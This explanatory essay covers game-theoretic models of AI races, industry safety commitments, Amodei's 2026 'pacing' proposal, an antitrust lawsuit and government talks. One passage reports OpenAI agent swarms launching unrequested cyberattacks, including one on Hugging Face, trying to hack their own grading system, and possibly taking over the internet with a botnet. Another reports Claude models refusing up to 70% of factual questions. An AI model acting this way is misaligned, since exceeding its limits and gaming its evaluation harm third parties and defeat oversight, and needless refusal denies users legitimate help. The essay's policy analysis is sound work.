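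The low threshold depends heavily on setting *c* at 2, which makes reaching superintelligence alone much worse than mutual restraint. Someone who thinks the winner could control its AI and dominate its rivals would set *c* above 10, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma again. The disagreement is therefore about how dangerous winning would be, which can't be determined from the table.

*Against racing to AGI* shows more openly how each assumption affects the result. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with payoffs that favor racing and change them one at a time:

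| Assumption added | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Cooperating pays when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 | Never |
| A race is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Never |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Never, though the choices tie at *p* = 1 |
| Working together reduces the danger | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | *p* > 1/3 |

Some critics of the race framing doubt that the winner would dominate, since a small lead may not be enough. Even if AI thirty steps beyond today's would defeat an opponent with AI fifteen steps beyond today's, it might not defeat one whose AI was only a step behind. A sudden burst of progress could produce a larger gap, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own system.

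The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, so one in three is not an estimate of how much trust the two countries need. Cooperation is clearly worthwhile only in the last row, which assumes that states share safety research and check each other's compliance as well as holding back. This is a good argument for keeping an agreement that works, but a weaker one for stopping first and hoping that an agreement follows.

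Threats could also make defecting alone less attractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, under which states would deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. They are unsure whether states should try it. If developers learned to defend their data centers against covert sabotage and cyberattacks, states could carry out the threat only with missiles, and an attack based on a mistaken suspicion could start a nuclear war.

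In her 2023 Time essay *AI is not an arms race*, Katja Grace raised the danger of losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues cite the essay when they warn that AI itself might win the race and all of humanity lose. A state in an AI race could lose everything even if it avoided the usual dangers of an arms race, which are being overtaken and provoking a war.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) conclude more cautiously in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that racing is not always a state's best choice, and that under some conditions a moratorium is in the state's own interest. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, leaves open whether those conditions hold today. Dung contributed to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and to the work by Rendall and colleagues, and co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent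 results would be.

### A rival that sees less danger

All these arguments depend on what each state believes, and rivals may estimate the danger differently. Suppose a cautious state has the payoffs from *The Manhattan Trap*, but its rival thinks superintelligence will be easy to control and values reaching it alone at 12. The rival will race whatever the cautious state does. The cautious state knows this, and because it would get 0 for holding back and 1 for racing, it races too. One side's optimism is enough to prevent cooperation, even if the other side is right about the danger. Askell and colleagues described the same problem among companies, where careful developers expect careless ones to get ahead and so have less reason to stay careful.

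A state can also race while fully aware of the danger. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build it. They would wait if they thought the chance of China building it was only 5%, so reliable information about a rival could matter as much as agreement about the technology.

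Rendall and colleagues expect even responsible developers to disagree about what is safe. When several can each build a dangerous system, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. They also think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely but would also weaken the fear that is supposed to make states cooperate.

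One proposal is for a careful state to share its safety research even without an agreement, because it gains nothing if its rival loses control of its AI. The United States did something similar in the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A rival that won't slow down might still accept a safety measure if another state provides it for free.

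Some evidence suggests that people respond less to danger than these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and brought a larger immediate payoff, but it built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The data did not support the prediction that behavior would differ between risk levels. The researchers instead attributed unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind. Each participant bore only their own risk, so the game did not test how people respond to a disaster that would harm both sides.

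### When the one behind gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models how a state's position in a race affects the risks it takes. Two states gradually learn about a powerful technology. In each round, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. Both states consider a disaster worse than losing. A state that masters the technology completely can deploy it without risk.

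The state that is behind gambles when it would hate to lose and its less advanced technology still has a decent chance of winning. A state that is hopelessly behind has little to gain from a gamble, and one that doesn't much mind losing would rather avoid a disaster. A state that gambles may also lead the one in front to take more risks, to finish the race before its rival causes a disaster. If a state that is ready to gamble catches up, the danger can fall, because it can then compete using a version of the technology it understands better. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a closer race is more dangerous.

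Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk. In one example with fairly low enmity, they varied the chance that each deployment of a state's most powerful version would cause a disaster. When that chance was above about 20%, neither state deployed anything while one was ahead, and both chose a weaker version if they drew level. Below about 17%, both always deployed the most powerful version they had. Research that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further cuts would reduce the overall risk, because both states would already be deploying their most powerful versions.

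This result complicates the proposals to share safety research. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back small improvements until they have made the technology much safer, or work on making a weaker version safe enough for states to prefer it. By contrast, Fudenberg and Koh found that faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because in their model it lets firms that are pacing themselves move faster without any risk, so they give up less by holding back. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, safety research reduces the risk of a gamble without removing it, which makes recklessness less dangerous.

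Stafford and colleagues caution against using their results to justify helping whichever state is behind. A state with no chance of winning may become dangerous as it starts to catch up, and outsiders could easily misjudge its progress. Reducing enmity is a safer aim, because in their model it never increases the risk of disaster.

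## Have AI developers managed to cooperate?

AI developers have promised to cooperate several times, but until 2026 outsiders usually could not check whether they kept these promises. OpenAI made one of the first in its 2018 charter. It said that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). The charter left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and OpenAI has kept competing with every other leading developer.

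Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research and good practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. The public could check whether a company had published a framework, but nobody could force the company to follow it.

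In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published the results. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's models too willing to help with simulated misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. The exchange showed that close rivals could inspect each other's work. But the models were already on the market, so neither company had to slow down or reveal an unfinished product.

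### Promises that depend on rivals

Some safety frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards if its rivals do not match them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already created a serious danger, Anthropic would add little to it by lowering its own safeguards. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take.

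Such clauses limit what a careful company can lose to a careless one, which may make it more willing to adopt strict rules. They can also lead companies to relax their safeguards one after another. Suppose three companies have the same clause and one releases a dangerous model without safeguards. The second relaxes its own safeguards in response, and the third can then cite both as a reason to do the same. Each company decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, so a mistaken judgment about a rival could start the same sequence.

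A conditional promise can also encourage restraint. Lawfare quotes a market-leading company that expects to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably do the same. A company that means this would cooperate, but it would need a way to check that the others were cooperating too.

### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September 2026, the head of Anthropic called on the whole industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents also tried to hack the system grading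 them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He added that Anthropic and others had had similar, less severe incidents.

Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He believed that current models were far more useful to study, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By pacing he meant that developers would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had done so.

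The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. In the first, each leading developer would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other developers.

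Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wanted governments to help, partly because some of the necessary conversations might be illegal without a narrow antitrust waiver.

The last step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, mainly China's. Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to reach. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

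Amodei also set a limit on how far democracies could slow down without China. Their pacing would be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes", according to a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). If they slowed more than that, Chinese projects would overtake them. Aschenbrenner also wanted to use a lead for safety, but he wanted to build a larger one first.

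Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but the American lead was only some months, so American companies could not gain that much time by slowing down together unless their lead grew or China also slowed down. The second step could still provide a few useful months, but the full benefit depends on the third step, which Amodei considered especially difficult.

### The response

Rival executives endorsed the essay within hours. Berkowitz reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to bring in evaluators too. That evening Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. The executives endorsed slowing down in principle but did not agree on how much to slow down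 or who would decide.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they refused, he said, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to shape rules for their own benefit.

Daring a company to slow down first is a reasonable test of which steps it can take alone without losing out, but a poor test of whether it sincerely wants a collective slowdown, because a company that does could still lose by going first.

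The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, because expensive rules can protect large companies from new competitors. But Amodei's later proposals would also expose Anthropic to rules it could not easily control. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei opposed any broad federal ban on stricter state laws and thought that companies that complied with AI legislation should still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

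Trump rejected Amodei's proposal. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that he first objected that pacing would give China an advantage, then called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His opposition mattered because the plan needed the government to relax antitrust law, bind reluctant companies and negotiate with China.

Other critics accepted that AI was dangerous but did not want its developers in charge of the response. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition could cause a race to the bottom. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questioned whether the industry should police itself. This is more an argument for public regulation, which Amodei also wanted, than one against slowing down.

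Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's broader strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Anthropic tries to show that careful development can succeed commercially, so that competitors copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei described one way this works. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. According to Amodei, those companies soon take more interest in it. He admitted that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was encouraging its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and he considered even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

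### Could an agreement be illegal?

A pact to slow AI development would commit competitors to improving their products more slowly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* reported in 2025 that people inside AI companies feared antitrust scrutiny if they worked with competitors, and that Anthropic had asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination were allowed.

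Within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the potential victims as paid subscribers. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

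*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

The plaintiffs use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or new legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that cooperation with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs cite these statements as evidence of intent. The court will have to decide whether the companies agreed to limit output or only endorsed a direction.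 Whatever the outcome, the case may discourage companies from asking in public what the law allows.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether cooperation to slow or coordinate AI releases should get special protection. Most of the answers published in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. For example, before companies carry out a plan, the Department of Justice could tell them in a business review letter whether it expects to challenge the plan. Several experts thought courts could already distinguish narrow safety cooperation from an excuse to stop competing, and one suggested using a technical standards organization.

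One expert doubted that courts could weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The precedent makes an agreement on release dates riskier than one on how to test a model. Lawfare makes a similar distinction, describing a coordinated pause as the most acute form of the antitrust problem.

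In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose ways to structure safety talks without one. The Chamber's experts mostly agree that an exemption is unnecessary, but that does not show that the companies asked for one in bad faith, since legal uncertainty gives even an honest company a reason to ask.

Legislation would avoid much of the problem, because companies that obey the same law do not need an agreement with one another. One of the Chamber's experts preferred this solution, arguing that major developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives.

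### What the companies did next

The Trump administration chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies also promised to work to stop their systems from hacking others in unintended ways.

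The accord extended part of Amodei's first step to more companies, but it was not a pacing agreement. Basu summarizes its terms as an instruction to press ahead and for companies to police themselves. On the day of the signing, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. Amodei said the accord was only a start, while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

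Anthropic and OpenAI have since gone beyond the accord. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

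These arrangements improve on the Seoul commitments because outsiders can now see some of what a company does in private. They are less useful for enforcing an agreement on speed. A rival would want to know when the company planned to start its next training run, but the company would want to redact that sort of commercial secret. The evaluators also cannot stop a run, and both companies let them in voluntarily.

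Anthropic took a more direct step in November by postponing the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company moved the start from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its safeguards were not ready (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*). This partly answers Sacks's dare, since Anthropic delayed its model before any law or agreement required it to.

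Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out. Some simple arithmetic shows how much the difference could matter. Suppose that each generation of AI helps to build the next, and that the wait adds its full length to the cycle:

| Time to build a generation without a wait | Slowdown from a 14-day wait | Slowdown from a 60-day wait | Slowdown from a 90-day wait |
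|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 7% | 25% | 33% |
| 90 days | 13% | 40% | 50% |
| 30 days | 32% | 67% | 75% |

A fixed wait barely affects slow development but greatly slows the very fast cycles Amodei fears most. The true slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own waiting period could grow over time.

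Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors were not alarmed. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the fear that investors will always punish a company for slowing down.

### Has AI development slowed down?

No broad measure yet shows that AI progress has slowed. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into a single index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Its November 2026 newsletter reported that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, had raised the record from 169 to 174. That gain equals about four months' progress at the earlier rate, and Epoch judged that the model had beaten the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it soon afterwards.

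These releases are weak evidence about whether pacing can work, because the companies had probably started building both models before Amodei's essay appeared. A training run postponed from November to January could not affect the index until 2027. Even then, outsiders would find it hard to separate the effect of a six-week delay from ordinary differences between models. A better early sign would be a second company postponing a training run, or several companies adopting the same waiting period.

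Developers have found it easier to cooperate on dangerous information. On 5 December, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies had made their discoveries separately. They told the American government first, and did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods. Both also brought forward their own move to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect.

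Each company gave up the chance to publish an impressive result, but neither had to fall behind the other. Publication could also have harmed both of them, since they depend on the same internet as everyone else. An agreement to slow down would require a much larger sacrifice from each company and give it more to gain by cheating.

### Talks between governments

The United States and China have made a small start on cooperation. During a state visit in September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed these steps in his second essay. A hotline could help prevent either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either country builds.

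Two of Amodei's aims would conflict in a pacing agreement. He wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports and to work with China on safety. The controls may lengthen the American lead, which would give democracies more time to slow down, but a deal that preserved that lead would also keep China behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept permanent second place, and that the United States should use the threat of restrictions to encourage a mutual deal. If he is right, American negotiators may eventually have to offer to relax some of the controls in return for limits they can verify.

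Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Independent checks could eventually help governments verify a slowdown, but the compact's proposed subjects do not include a limit on the speed of development.
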